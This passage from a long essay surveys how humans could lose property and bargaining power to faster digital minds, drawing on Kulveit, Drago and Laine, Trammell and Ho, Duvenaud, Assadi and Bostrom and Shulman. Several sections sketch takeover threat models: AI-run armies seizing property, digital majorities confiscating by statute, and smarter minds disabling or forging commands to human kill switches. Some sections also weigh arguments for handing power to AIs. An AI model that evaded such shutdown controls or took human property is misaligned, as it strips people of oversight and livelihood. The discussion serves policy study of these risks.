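Jan Kulveit expects the problem to grow with the gap in ability. He compares humans among far more capable minds to a five-year-old with her parents. The parents can usually change what she wants, sometimes by force or manipulation, but often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. She also knows so little about the world that an adult could easily cheat her. An adult human might likewise sign away a fortune willingly, and a court would have no theft to punish.

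Laws protect children from some of this, and Kulveit suggests that humans may need similar protection from more capable minds. That would mean giving up the common economic assumption that adults know what they want and should be free to trade for it. Liberal countries already make exceptions, such as for addictive drugs, without treating adults as children in general. But most parents love their children and want them to grow up able to look after themselves, and a human's digital guardian might have neither motive. Choosing a guardian would also raise the same problem as choosing a financial adviser.

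### The security of ownership records

Even a careful investor with an honest adviser depends on records. Owning a share or a bank balance usually means that a company or government keeps an entry for it in a database. Cryptography protects many of these records. An owner's device can authorize a transfer by using a secret number, the private key, to produce a digital signature that anyone can check with a matching public key. Anyone who could work out the private key from the public one could sign transfers in the owner's name, and the forged signatures would pass the same check.

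In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

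Three days earlier, the Bank of England had told lenders to make the same switch as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). Banks and share registries can also compare a suspicious transfer with older records and reverse it. Bitcoin has no central authority to do that, so a thief with a forged signature would normally keep the money. Humans would therefore be safer with records that an institution can correct, provided the institution is willing to do so.

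### Possible remedies

Exchanges could end most speed races by trading in timed batches. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then fill them all at a single price, instead of one at a time, so arriving a microsecond earlier would bring no advantage. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Budish had earlier helped to propose batch auctions.

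Taiwan offers a test because its exchange held an auction every five seconds until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and credits the switch with higher trading volume and lower costs. Citadel Securities is a trading firm with an interest in that conclusion. Other data show that trading costs in Taiwan jumped on the day of the switch and then settled at the new level. Both results are hard to interpret because the pandemic was just beginning.

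A study by Lee and colleagues, which Aldridge summarizes, is more relevant to slow human investors. It found that after the switch, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but faster traders took more of the gains and individual investors in the smaller companies lost more. Aldridge, whose company is developing a rival market design, stresses the drawbacks of batching, especially the delay before news can affect prices.

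Batch auctions would do little about adverse selection. Taiwan was already using them when Barber and colleagues found that individuals were losing 3.8 percentage points a year. Much longer intervals would not solve this either, because one auction a day would give a person time to read the news but, at a speed ratio of 1,000, would give digital minds almost three years to study it.

A legal duty of loyalty, which would require AI advisers to put their clients' interests first, looks more useful. Because AI systems cannot currently have legal duties, the company running the adviser would have to pay damages if the adviser broke the rule. A regulator could also catch dishonesty that no single client could detect. With 10,000 clients whose returns varied independently, a 1-point shortfall would be obvious within a year. Real clients' returns would tend to move together, because an adviser often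 recommends the same investments to many people. The regulator should therefore also test the adviser with invented clients and see whether its recommendations change when a commission is on offer.

Shareholders can protect themselves from dilution if they have the first right to buy new shares at the price offered to outsiders. British company law gives them this right by default, although they can vote to waive it. In the earlier example, each old share would come with the right to pay $50 for a new one that will be worth $75. A retiree with no cash to spare could sell that right for $25 and end up with the original $100. The right does not stop managers from overpaying suppliers in which they have a stake. The law could require shareholders with no stake in the supplier to approve such contracts, and humans would benefit from the votes of digital shareholders who had read them.

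A market for humans only would keep out the best-informed traders, which would move prices toward the top row of the table. But people would have a strong reason to secretly let an AI choose their trades, and a ban on AI advice would deprive them of help against fraud and dilution. If the same shares also traded elsewhere, anyone with access to both markets could profit from price differences. If they traded nowhere else, human sellers would have fewer buyers, and prices would be less accurate.

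Slowing down large transfers would probably protect people better than slowing down the whole market. A law could give people 30 days to cancel any sale or gift of more than a tenth of their wealth, which would leave time to notice a forged signature or reconsider after a persuasive conversation. Buyers would pay less for property under such a rule because the seller could back out if the price rose, and because a digital buyer with a speed ratio of 1,000 would experience the wait as 82 years. Gifts have no buyer to deter, so the delay would inconvenience honest people very little.

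## How people lose bargaining power when their work is not needed

A law that lets people cancel a bad sale helps them only while somebody enforces it. Governments have had practical reasons to look after their people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need gives people bargaining power, the ability to get things by giving or withholding something others need. If machines filled all three roles, people might keep their legal rights, but their refusal to cooperate would no longer affect others much.

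### Why governments and companies invest in people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why states and large companies care about ordinary people. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten whoever is in charge, for instance by voting or rebelling.

Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education, which adds $400,000 to the child's lifetime earnings. At a tax rate of 30%, and ignoring interest, the government gets back $120,000, so even a ruler who doesn't care about children has a reason to fund schools. If machines cut the gain in earnings to $50,000, the government gets back only $15,000. Drago and Laine accept that parents may still want human teachers, but they think the state will have lost its incentive to pay for them.

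Weapons have shifted bargaining power before. Bronze was so scarce that it could equip only a small elite of charioteers, who dominated the battlefield. Iron could equip a large part of the population, so massed infantry replaced the charioteers. Power spread more widely and, according to Drago and Laine, economic inequality fell. Robot soldiers could make armies depend on a few people again, or on none.

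### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of society without any AI plotting against them. People influence large institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because the institutions cannot run without people. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

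In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and labor income about 60%. Companies therefore mostly serve people who earned their money by working for companies. If AI does the work, wages no longer pay for this spending, and companies look for other customers. Firms that insist on human decision-makers lose business to firms that don't. Employers and students who see this coming invest less in human skills, which speeds up the replacement. In the milder outcome, people stay rich while most of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the worse one, suppliers of human necessities close because their customers have too little money.

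Governments would also have less reason to keep their citizens productive if their revenue came from AI profits. Today, police and soldiers can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising, so a government has to avoid angering the people it recruits them from. Machines in those roles might do neither, and AI surveillance could help a government break up a protest before it grew.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) expects politics to protect people, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and his co-authors agree that elections might continue, but they expect politicians to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Voters would then choose the politicians but have little effect on policy.

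The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AIs also create and pass on ideas, a belief that harms humans could survive without human followers. Human culture might still flourish on a small scale. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the cultures of Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools than ever for making and sharing traditional art but remain marginal within modern states. Cultural change could affect human security because respect for old promises to humans is a cultural belief, and it would have to last among minds that humans did not raise.

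People might try to use one institution to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and support everyone else. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that this would make people depend on the state at the same time as the state stops depending on them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while some essential jobs still required people, those workers could strike. Most other people might still lose out. In a simplified model that Kulveit and his co-authors present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

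### Property as an enforced record

People who live off investments depend on the state, as people who live off welfare do. Jan Kulveit points out that a row in an ownership database counts only because the state can detect people who ignore it, has the force to stop them and is willing to use it. Owners can lose their property when those in power stop respecting it, as happened under communist and colonial governments.

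A retiree with $1 million in shares and a pensioner with a state pension of $40,000 a year both depend on others to enforce their claims. The retiree may have an advantage if powerful minds own the same kind of shares and don't want anyone to tamper with the ownership records.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine expect AI to affect governments much as oil has affected countries that depend on it. A government with oil can fund itself without a productive population. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average developed country, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that a shift toward relying on AI for revenue as much as these two countries rely on oil would be a sign of trouble. They think AI would have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run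 the industry, the army and the government.

They mainly mean states and companies that humans still control, at least at first. For everyone else, it may make little difference who gets the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* treats income that goes to foreigners and income that goes to autonomous AI as equivalent for a country's own population.

The evidence on oil is less gloomy than the comparison suggests. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada industrialized with the help of resource revenue and stayed democratic, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Victor Menaldo blames bad institutions, which he argues both hold countries back and leave them reliant on resources. Many studies also make oil states look worse than they should by comparing them with equally rich countries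 that have no oil, even though most oil states would have been poorer without it.

In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) tried to explain why some oil states provide generous welfare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and a single autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s on. By 2010, deaths per thousand births had fallen from 159 to 9 among children in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 among infants in Equatorial Guinea.

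Sultan Said of Oman had oil money too. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defense and 0.8% to education, and he told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." Then a Marxist rebellion in the south threatened to spread to the whole country. In 1970 his son Qaboos overthrew him with British support and started building schools, and the number in Oman rose from 3 that year to 68 by 1973.

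Eibl and Hertog tested whether this pattern holds elsewhere by comparing countries that faced a mass movement against the regime with a weighted mix of countries that did not, matched on earlier trends. The table shows the estimated effect on secondary school enrollment over the next 15 years, in percentage points, with the number of affected countries in parentheses.

| Aim of the movement | Oil-rich countries | Oil-poor countries |
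|---|---|---|
| To take over the central government | +15.0 (9) | −0.5 (13) |
| To break away from the country | +0.4 (4) | −5.5 (6) |

The two middle figures, −0.5 and +0.4, are indistinguishable from zero. Nine countries is a small sample, and the overall result holds for leftist movements but not for religious or fascist ones. Still, the result fits the argument about bargaining power well, because rulers with oil paid for schools when they had both the money and a reason to fear the public.

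If rulers provide welfare because they fear revolt, humans facing a digital majority could lose it, because machines could remove that fear. For a ruler with $10 billion a year in oil income and a 20% chance of losing it to a revolt, welfare spending that cuts the chance to 5% is worth up to $1.5 billion a year. If surveillance and armed drones have already cut the chance to 1%, welfare is worth at most $100 million a year. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare systems to last once they exist, since cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. Drago and Laine doubt this, because a regime can always go back to repression. A regime with machine police would also have less to fear if opponents did rally.

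Norway has avoided these problems without a revolt. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable and fairly honest bureaucracy when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already highly democratic did not. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) offers an explanation with a formal model in which leaders who face no limits on their power before they rely on resource money have little incentive to accept any afterwards.

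Norway's experience is a reason to set up strong institutions before AI produces most of a country's income. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, and Norwegians are the only large group of voters there. A human minority in a mostly digital country would have neither advantage.

### Transfers to people who do not work

Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that essentially every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor brings in little, such as the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. They see no law of nature that would stop these transfers from continuing indefinitely. Each taxpayer pays because the others support a legal system that punishes evasion, and this could remain true when the taxpayers own robots.

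This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people without useful work must end up with nothing, but it is less reassuring about a digital majority. Most workers expect to grow old, any of them could become disabled, and many have parents or children who need support, so they have personal reasons to vote for these transfers. Old and disabled people can usually vote too. An AI built from scratch would never become an elderly human and would have no human parents. Brain emulations would remember being human, and some might have living relatives, so the reply applies better to a majority of emulations.

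### From charity to kill switches

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces it, without considering how much money each would pay out.

Charity gives people no control. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who will cooperate only with owners who give something to everyone else. Suppose this cooperation is worth *b* a year to each owner and the gift costs *t*. An owner who stops giving saves *t* every year but, from the following year on, also loses *b* every year. If a dollar next year is worth *δ* dollars today, it pays to keep giving as long as

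t ≤ δb

With *δ* = 0.95 and *b* = $1 million, an owner would give as much as $950,000 a year. But the owners could cooperate just as well without giving anything, and they would all be richer. The recipients could not prevent this, because the formula doesn't depend on anything they do. Minds running 1,000 times as fast as humans could fit almost three years of negotiation into a day and agree to stop giving before anyone noticed. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on charity.

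A basic income gives people a legal claim, which they can defend by voting for politicians who tax and regulate companies. One advantage over owning shares is that a persuasive AI cannot easily talk people out of their income for life if the law bans borrowing against future payments. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* recommends tying the payment to capital income so that it keeps up with the economy. But the scheme fails if companies move abroad, if human votes lose their force or if digital minds claim the same payment. Drago and Laine worry that countries paying a basic income would fall behind countries that don't. That handicap would be slight if supporting humans cost 0.01% of output.

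A state with a sovereign wealth fund owns shares itself, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps to finance public services. A large fund could also buy into private companies that small savers cannot reach, which would help humans keep up with the market. But a government that no longer answered to its citizens could keep the money. The fund would probably also need AI managers, and a disloyal one could harm the whole country at once.

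Individually owned capital, often called universal basic capital, removes the state as an intermediary. People receive their own shares, with votes and dividends, and the law may limit their right to sell. Trammell and Ho suggest that spreading ownership could protect even people who don't care about it, by making it harder for a few owners to dominate everyone else. Small shareholders facing smarter minds would have the problems described earlier, such as dilution and contracts they cannot understand. Millions of them would also struggle to vote as a bloc, and their shares would still be records in a database.

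Trammell and Ho's most extreme proposal is to give citizens equipment with a built-in device that lets them direct it, shut it down or destroy it. People could then do something like going on strike, without needing a court to make the threat work. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that putting such devices in critical infrastructure would be very risky.

The threat to shut down machines would also weaken in a fast-growing economy. If people shut down a tenth of all machines, an economy that doubles every year could replace them in about eight weeks, and one that doubles every month, as in Hanson's scenario, in under five days. The threat would be stronger against things that are slow to replace, such as large power plants, although people might need the electricity too.

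Smarter minds could look for ways to disable the switches, forge the owners' commands or build machines without them. If people took an hour to agree on a shutdown, minds that think 1,000 times as fast would have the equivalent of about six weeks to respond. Some of the machines might also be running digital minds. Shutting down those machines could amount to killing someone, or at least to stopping them against their will, which would give the digital majority a strong reason to take the switches away.

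Trammell and Ho expect technology to create more ways of giving people control over machines, but warn that the politically feasible options may start to shrink. Workers can still strike for a share of the capital, and a government that relies on their taxes has a reason to listen. Once machines have replaced them, workers would have much less to offer in return for the same share.

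## Ways human property could be taken

Humans who had lost their bargaining power might still own shares, land and bank accounts. Expropriation means taking such property without fair payment, by force or by law. *Give AIs a stake in the future* points out that if AIs outcompete humans economically, humanity's entire stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. These protections could fail in several ways, some much harder to notice than others.

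### Violent seizure

The attacker could be a single AI, a group of AIs or a government with an army of machines. Bostrom and Shulman think rivals may try to outgrow each other before they fight. A society that takes unclaimed resources, especially in space, could soon dwarf the others and then coerce them with little loss to itself. Humans might therefore be in the most danger after a long peace.

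An attacker who kills a country's human workers destroys its production, but one who hacks its machines gets them in working order. Humans who own robot factories but don't work in them would also be tempting targets, because the factories would run just as well without them.

Humans would notice a seizure, but perhaps too late to stop it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed in an interview with 80,000 Hours how people can check a claim to power. If somebody announces on the radio today that they are the new president, people can call soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. But if a few people with administrator access control a robot army, outsiders may not learn who is in charge until the robots attack someone.

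Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to share control of any AI army or police force. They also suggest "treaty bots", AIs that two parties build together to enforce an agreement. But a less capable party might miss a flaw that the other had hidden in the design. The less capable party could instead design the bot itself and let the other inspect it, though humans might not be able to design one good enough.

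Humans could also make an attack damaging to the attackers. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Assadi points out that insurgents often do a lot of damage even when they lose, and that computers are easier to break than land. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replies that owners would guard their computers better as the computers became more valuable.

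### Confiscation by statute

A digital majority that controlled the legislature could take human property without violence. It could nationalize companies that humans own, limit how much a biological human may own, or pay compensation far below the market price. Even if humans could read the bill, they might not have time to respond. If digital minds thought 1,000 times faster than humans, a year of debate would take them less than nine hours, so a law could go from first draft to final vote overnight.

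One reader of *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay that doubts AI would honor human claims to the universe, thinks existing wealth could survive the arrival of very capable AI. On this view, the people in charge would want to keep the social order that made them rich, and everyone else would be too busy to overthrow it. Another reader objects that new elites have often used technological change to push out old ones. Even if the first reader is right, the argument covers only the transition, and a digital majority would have plenty of time afterwards to reconsider the arrangement.

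Owning assets in several countries would help if those countries had different majorities. If any confiscation law had to wait a set period of calendar time before taking effect, humans would have a chance to go to court or move their money.

### Taxes on land and wealth

Duvenaud points out that people already defend property taxes by arguing that the taxes push older owners out of houses too big for them and make room for families. Digital minds could make the same argument about land humans occupy.

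Suppose a family earns $100,000 a year from a farm, and data centers would pay $5 million a year to rent the land. If investors want a 5% return, the land is worth $100 million. An annual tax on its market value lowers the price, because a buyer would have to pay the tax too. The price is

P = R/(i + t)

where R is the yearly rent, i is the return investors want and t is the tax rate.

| Tax rate | Price of the land | Tax due each year |
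|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $0 |
| 1% | $83 million | $0.8 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| 45% | $10 million | $4.5 million |

The tax becomes expropriation somewhere between a rate of 1% and a rate of 45%. At 1%, the family owes eight times what the farm earns and will probably have to sell, but it leaves with $83 million. At 45%, the state takes nine-tenths of the land's rental value, and the family has lost nine-tenths of its wealth though it still holds the title.

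A wealth tax could take human property more slowly. If everyone paid 2% a year and the government invested the proceeds for digital minds alone, then for humans who earned the market return and spent 3% of their wealth a year, their share of total wealth would halve in 14 years, instead of 23 without the tax.

Everybody would know the rate of a land tax, but humans would have trouble proving that the tax was aimed at them, because digital landowners would owe it too. Those landowners would at least help oppose very high rates. The law could also exempt a home and enough land to feed the people living in it, or let owners postpone the tax until they sell.

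### Inflation

A government that controls the currency can take wealth without changing who legally owns anything. When it creates money and spends it, prices rise, and people with cash, bonds or fixed pensions can buy less. If prices rise 10% a month, a fixed pension loses 68% of its value in a year. Shares and land hold their value better, so inflation would hurt people on a fixed basic income much more than Hanson's diversified investors.

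The usual protection is to link payments to a price index, but that could fail in a mostly digital economy without anybody intending it. Price indexes typically weight each product by its share of total spending. If human food made up 0.01% of spending, an eightfold rise in its price would add only 0.07% to the index. Cheaper computing could easily cancel that out, so the official figures would show no inflation while people went hungry. Payments to humans should therefore follow the price of what humans buy, such as food, housing and medical care.

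### Changing who may own what

Legislators or judges could also change the rules about who can own property. They might decide that humans are no longer competent to control companies run by much faster minds, and appoint guardians to manage human property, as courts do for children. People would still legally own their assets but lose control of them. A law could also transfer land to whoever would use it most productively.

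Assadi's proposal to let AIs own property would end human ownership of the AIs themselves. On AXRP, Assadi accepts this, comparing it to the end of slave ownership, and says people would keep their land, their other companies and their shares in AI developers. A developer whose main assets are its models could lose much of its value. Assadi suggests that the developer might keep a claim to part of an AI's earnings, which would reduce the loss.

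The rules for new kinds of property may matter even more. Bostrom and Shulman observe that the overwhelming majority of future resources are in outer space, where existing property arrangements offer no stable framework. If the law gave asteroids to whoever reached them first, digital minds could claim nearly all of them. Humans would keep everything they had but end up with a tiny share of the total. They might not object at the time, since the rule would take nothing from them. It would be easier to agree on a human share before anybody could reach the asteroids.

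### Stronger moral claims to resources

Humans could also lose property if most minds, including many humans, came to believe that others deserved it more. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", which gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom use the less pejorative term "super-beneficiaries" for the same idea.

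Low running costs are only one way for digital minds to get more out of each dollar. Designers might also remove the boredom that makes human pleasures fade, or create pleasures stronger than any that humans can feel. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because an animal can lose all its future offspring within moments in a fire, while no single meal affects its reproduction nearly as much. A designed mind could feel pleasure as intense as the worst human pain.

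Many moral theories other than utilitarianism forbid taking one person's property just because somebody else would enjoy it more. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans could be in trouble even without utilitarianism, if societies applied common principles such as equal welfare payments and the freedom to have children.

A budget of $180 trillion a year would pay eight billion humans and one billion digital minds an equal basic income of $20,000 each. If the digital population doubled every year while the budget stayed the same, the payment would fall below $2,000, which in this example is the least a human can live on, after a little over six years. If the budget instead grew by 50% a year, the payment would fall below that level after almost 16 years.

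Paying humans more would solve this problem. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that many countries give disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people consider this unfair. By the same reasoning, a government could pay humans more because they need more to survive. In the example with a growing budget, paying every human $20,000 takes 89% of the money at the start but only 0.2% after 15 years, when humans would need the extra money most.

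According to the same critique, a very large digital population would produce most of the world's well-being, but that does not show that its members are super-beneficiaries, who get more well-being than humans do from each unit of resources. The critique also notes that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive than humans.

A government could also slow the growth in claims by limiting copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who creates a digital mind might first have to deposit enough money to support it, or obtain one of a limited number of permits.

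Duvenaud warns that people would still fight over who qualifies for a basic income and how much they get. If it were their only income, many would become full-time activists for their own group. The groups that multiplied fastest under the rules would also receive a growing share of the money.

Humans might defend their privileges by arguing that communities are entitled to favor their own members, as countries do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether this defense would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The same reasoning also might not exclude digital minds, since many people could be closer to a digital colleague or assistant than to a distant human stranger.

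Duvenaud imagines a family living comfortably on an acre of land, whose neighbors come to see this as "criminally decadent" because the same land and energy could support perhaps millions of digital minds that many find more sympathetic or morally better. People who argued for protecting the family might be accused of speciesism, or unfairly favoring their own species. Duvenaud thinks such advocacy could even become illegal in practice. The family would notice the argument against it, but its children might grow up agreeing with that argument.

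### Handing over power willingly

Some humans would need little persuading to give AIs more rights or power. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for and eventually many of the legal rights of adult humans. A reader of Beren's essay thinks that humanity will probably lose power even under strict regulation, and that this is not necessarily bad if it happens peacefully.

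Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, offers a moral argument for a handover. If AIs have well-being and preferences of their own, and humans seem likely to ignore these forever, someone who cares about all minds might want AIs to take control.

Duvenaud replies that it would be a strange coincidence if the best future required existing people to die or live badly. If humans keep control and later decide that a digital civilization would be wonderful, they can still create it. AIs that took over would also compete with each other, and Duvenaud expects competition to favor those that care most about growth. These AIs might mistreat weaker ones just as humans had.

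Another argument for letting go appeals to moral progress. People today are glad that medieval people could not lock in their values, so future minds may be just as glad that we could not lock in ours. Duvenaud calls this apparent progress an optical illusion. He argues that the past looks worse the further back we go because we judge it by our own values, and that the future would look worse too as values drifted away from ours. Wiblin answers that if there are moral facts, as there are scientific ones, we might be preserving our mistakes. Duvenaud grants this but doubts that AIs shaped by competition would care about the moral truth.

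The argument for waiting seems stronger because a handover would be very hard to reverse. Bostrom and Shulman similarly advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the desire to undo them.

Property could also change hands through private decisions. Parents might leave their money to a digital child, and people who had their brains emulated might keep their wealth afterward. The human share of wealth would then shrink without anyone's property being taken by force. If a majority of humans instead voted to end legal protection for everyone's property, they would be expropriating the humans who voted against it. A constitution could let people give away their own property without letting them vote away other people's.

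### Heat, land and air

Digital industry could harm humans even if nobody wanted their property or wished them ill. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, which turns into heat and adds about 0.04 watts per square meter over the Earth's surface. Using a hundred times as much would add about 4 watts per square meter, roughly the same as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and would eventually warm the planet by roughly 3°C. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than seven years. The oceans would delay much of the warming, so most of the machines might be running before people felt the full effect.

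This applies to nuclear power, including fusion, and to energy beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they take up land. Salib and Goldstein concede that humans may be doomed if AIs are short of energy and covering the whole Earth with solar panels is by far the cheapest way to get it. If fusion reactors in space cost almost as little, people might be fine.

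Digital minds also wouldn't need breathable air. They might even prefer to do without oxygen and moisture, which corrode metal. Removing the oxygen would be an enormous job, because the atmosphere contains about a million billion tons of it. Dust and toxic gases from mines and factories are a more immediate danger, especially if most voters are digital minds that don't breathe.

Humans may be too poor to pay for protection, even if they are much richer than today. If keeping the planet cool cost 0.1% of the world's output and humans received only 0.01%, their entire income would not cover it. They would need a legal right to a livable climate and the right to stop polluters. If courts only awarded damages, industry might be able to create dangerous conditions and compensate people for living in them.

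A civilization spread across the solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone, because the planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The most dangerous time would be after digital industry had filled much of the Earth but before it could expand cheaply into space. Beren thinks it would take centuries to build enough equipment in space to capture most of the Sun's energy, though much less would be enough to relieve the pressure on Earth.

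Even then, humans would need someone who could make a promise on behalf of all digital minds. Duvenaud compares humans to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified government could set aside part of the jungle for them. Without one, whoever lives next to the last trees has a reason to clear them, even if there is plenty of empty land elsewhere.

### Upheavals at digital speed

Any of these losses would become more likely if governments and constitutions changed more often, which is why Bostrom and Shulman worry about wars, revolutions and expropriations happening at the pace of digital minds. Suppose digital minds ran 1,000 times faster than humans and had one upheaval per 100 years of their experience. They would experience 50,000 years in 50 calendar years, and a human alive for that period would live through about 500 upheavals.

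If upheavals happen independently at an average rate of λ per experienced year, the chance of having none in T years is

P = e^(−λT)

For a 90% chance of no expropriation over T = 50,000 years, λ must be below one in about 475,000 years, which is longer than the roughly 300,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed.

Some upheavals would leave human property intact. But if each of the 500 had even a 1% chance of taking it, humans would have less than a 1% chance of keeping it through all of them. For a 90% chance of keeping it, the risk per upheaval would have to be about 0.02%.

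Digital minds would have less reason than humans to worry about frequent upheavals. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human could go through one upheaval every 100 years of its own experience, which would seem no more frequent to it than upheavals seem to people now. The majority might therefore consider its institutions stable while a human saw ten revolutions a year.

Some causes of upheaval would speed up much more than others. Digital minds could probably argue, negotiate, lose faith in a government and plan a coup much faster than people can. Financial panics and cyberattacks could also spread faster, and new generations of digital minds could arrive more often. Physical work would still take calendar time, and droughts and earthquakes would not happen any more often.

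Suppose some fraction of upheavals have causes that speed up 1,000-fold, while the rest still happen once per 100 calendar years. Even a small fraction makes a big difference over 50 years:

| Upheavals with causes that speed up | Expected number in 50 calendar years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 1% | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 50 | Practically zero |

These figures treat fast and slow causes as separate, but many upheavals need both. A revolution, for example, may require discontent and then weapons. If it usually takes 99 years of growing discontent and one year of physical preparation, and only the discontent speeds up, it would take about 1.1 calendar years instead of 100. A human would then see around 45 upheavals in 50 years instead of 500. If the preparation took 20 years, there would be only two or three.

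Keeping weapons slow to build and hard to hack would therefore protect humans even if politics became very fast. Cyberattacks are especially worrying because attackers can skip the physical preparation by taking over robots that others have already built.

### Losing some or losing everything

Humans might lose a tenth of their property in an upheaval, or all of it. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, thinks total expropriation is rare and usually irrational, because it makes other owners fear they will be next. Partial expropriation can be profitable, and Assadi thinks Thomas Jefferson's plan to acquire most of the land of Native American tribes would have been. Assadi expects that wars and revolutions will continue and that some people will lose property in them, but considers this very different from AIs taking everything.

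Assadi puts the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% if AIs get property rights, and says it might be twice as high if they do not. A large part of that risk is that one AI could become so capable that it no longer needs anyone else. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi says this is also the clearest case in which total expropriation would make sense, since there would be no other powerful owners to frighten.

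Writers who expect no arrangement to last see partial losses as steps toward total loss. Filan suggests that each of many AIs might have a 0.5% chance of trying to take some human property, and that others would have less reason to hold back once one had succeeded. If 1,000 AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would try would be over 99%. Assadi agrees that a chain reaction is possible, but thinks other AIs might stop the first thief to protect the property system. Duvenaud finds it plausible that humans could keep a small income forever and admits having no decisive argument against it, but thinks they would be very vulnerable.

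How often humans lost property could matter more than how much they lost each time. If every upheaval took 10% of what they owned, they would have 59% left after five and about 0.5% after 50. Growth could offset a 10% loss every year if their wealth otherwise grew by 27% a year, leaving them 14% richer annually. With ten such losses a year, as in the example of 500 upheavals in 50 years, their wealth would shrink by more than half every year.

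## The argument that seizing human property would endanger everyone's property

Digital minds that could easily rob humans might hold back because a robbery would make their own property less safe. Hanson was an early defender of this idea in *The Age of Em*. He points out that workers today do not kill retirees and take their savings, partly because they have personal ties to retirees and partly because doing so would destabilize the legal and financial systems that everyone relies on. He thinks ems might spare humans for similar reasons, if they share those systems and maintain social ties with humans.

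Hanson admits that the comparison is imperfect, because workers expect to retire but no em expects to become human. But ems would retire too. Hanson told Klein that an em might have a useful career of about 100 subjective years, then have to retire to a slower speed. If ems ran 1,000 times as fast as humans, that career would last about five weeks of calendar time. An em that seized humans' property because they were slow and unneeded would set a precedent that could be used against it when it retired a few weeks later.

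This argument relies on self-interest, and many people find that hard to accept. In *Retiring Humans*, a post about a talk to some 70 retired people, Hanson reports that they appreciated the comparison with their own position. But many still thought that only empathy stops others from robbing retirees, or stops Americans from invading Mexico and taking what is there.

### Giving AIs something to lose

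Assadi turns the argument into a proposal to give AIs with stable, long-lasting goals the right to refuse work, earn wages and own things such as land and shares, so that they have a stake in the property system. Assadi does not think this would make sense for models like Claude 4.5 Opus. The proposal differs from that of Salib and Goldstein, who expect AIs to want human labor, because Assadi assumes that humans may have no work to offer.

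Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property other than federal land is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every American who lives elsewhere. The other 49 states could take it by amending the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks that affection for Alaskans is part of why they don't, but that the biggest reason is that seizing the property would damage trust in property rights. People in other states would wonder who was next. They would also find less to buy, because a restaurant owner who might soon lose the restaurant has little reason to clean its floors.

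If this is right, digital minds would not need to share human values in order to respect human property. Assadi points out that secure property is not a universal human instinct. Hunter-gatherers typically expect a skilled hunter to share the kill, and may ridicule, ostracize or even murder one who refuses. Large societies protect property because they work badly otherwise. An AI that wanted only paperclips could likewise decide to earn money and buy them rather than start a revolution, since a revolution might fail.

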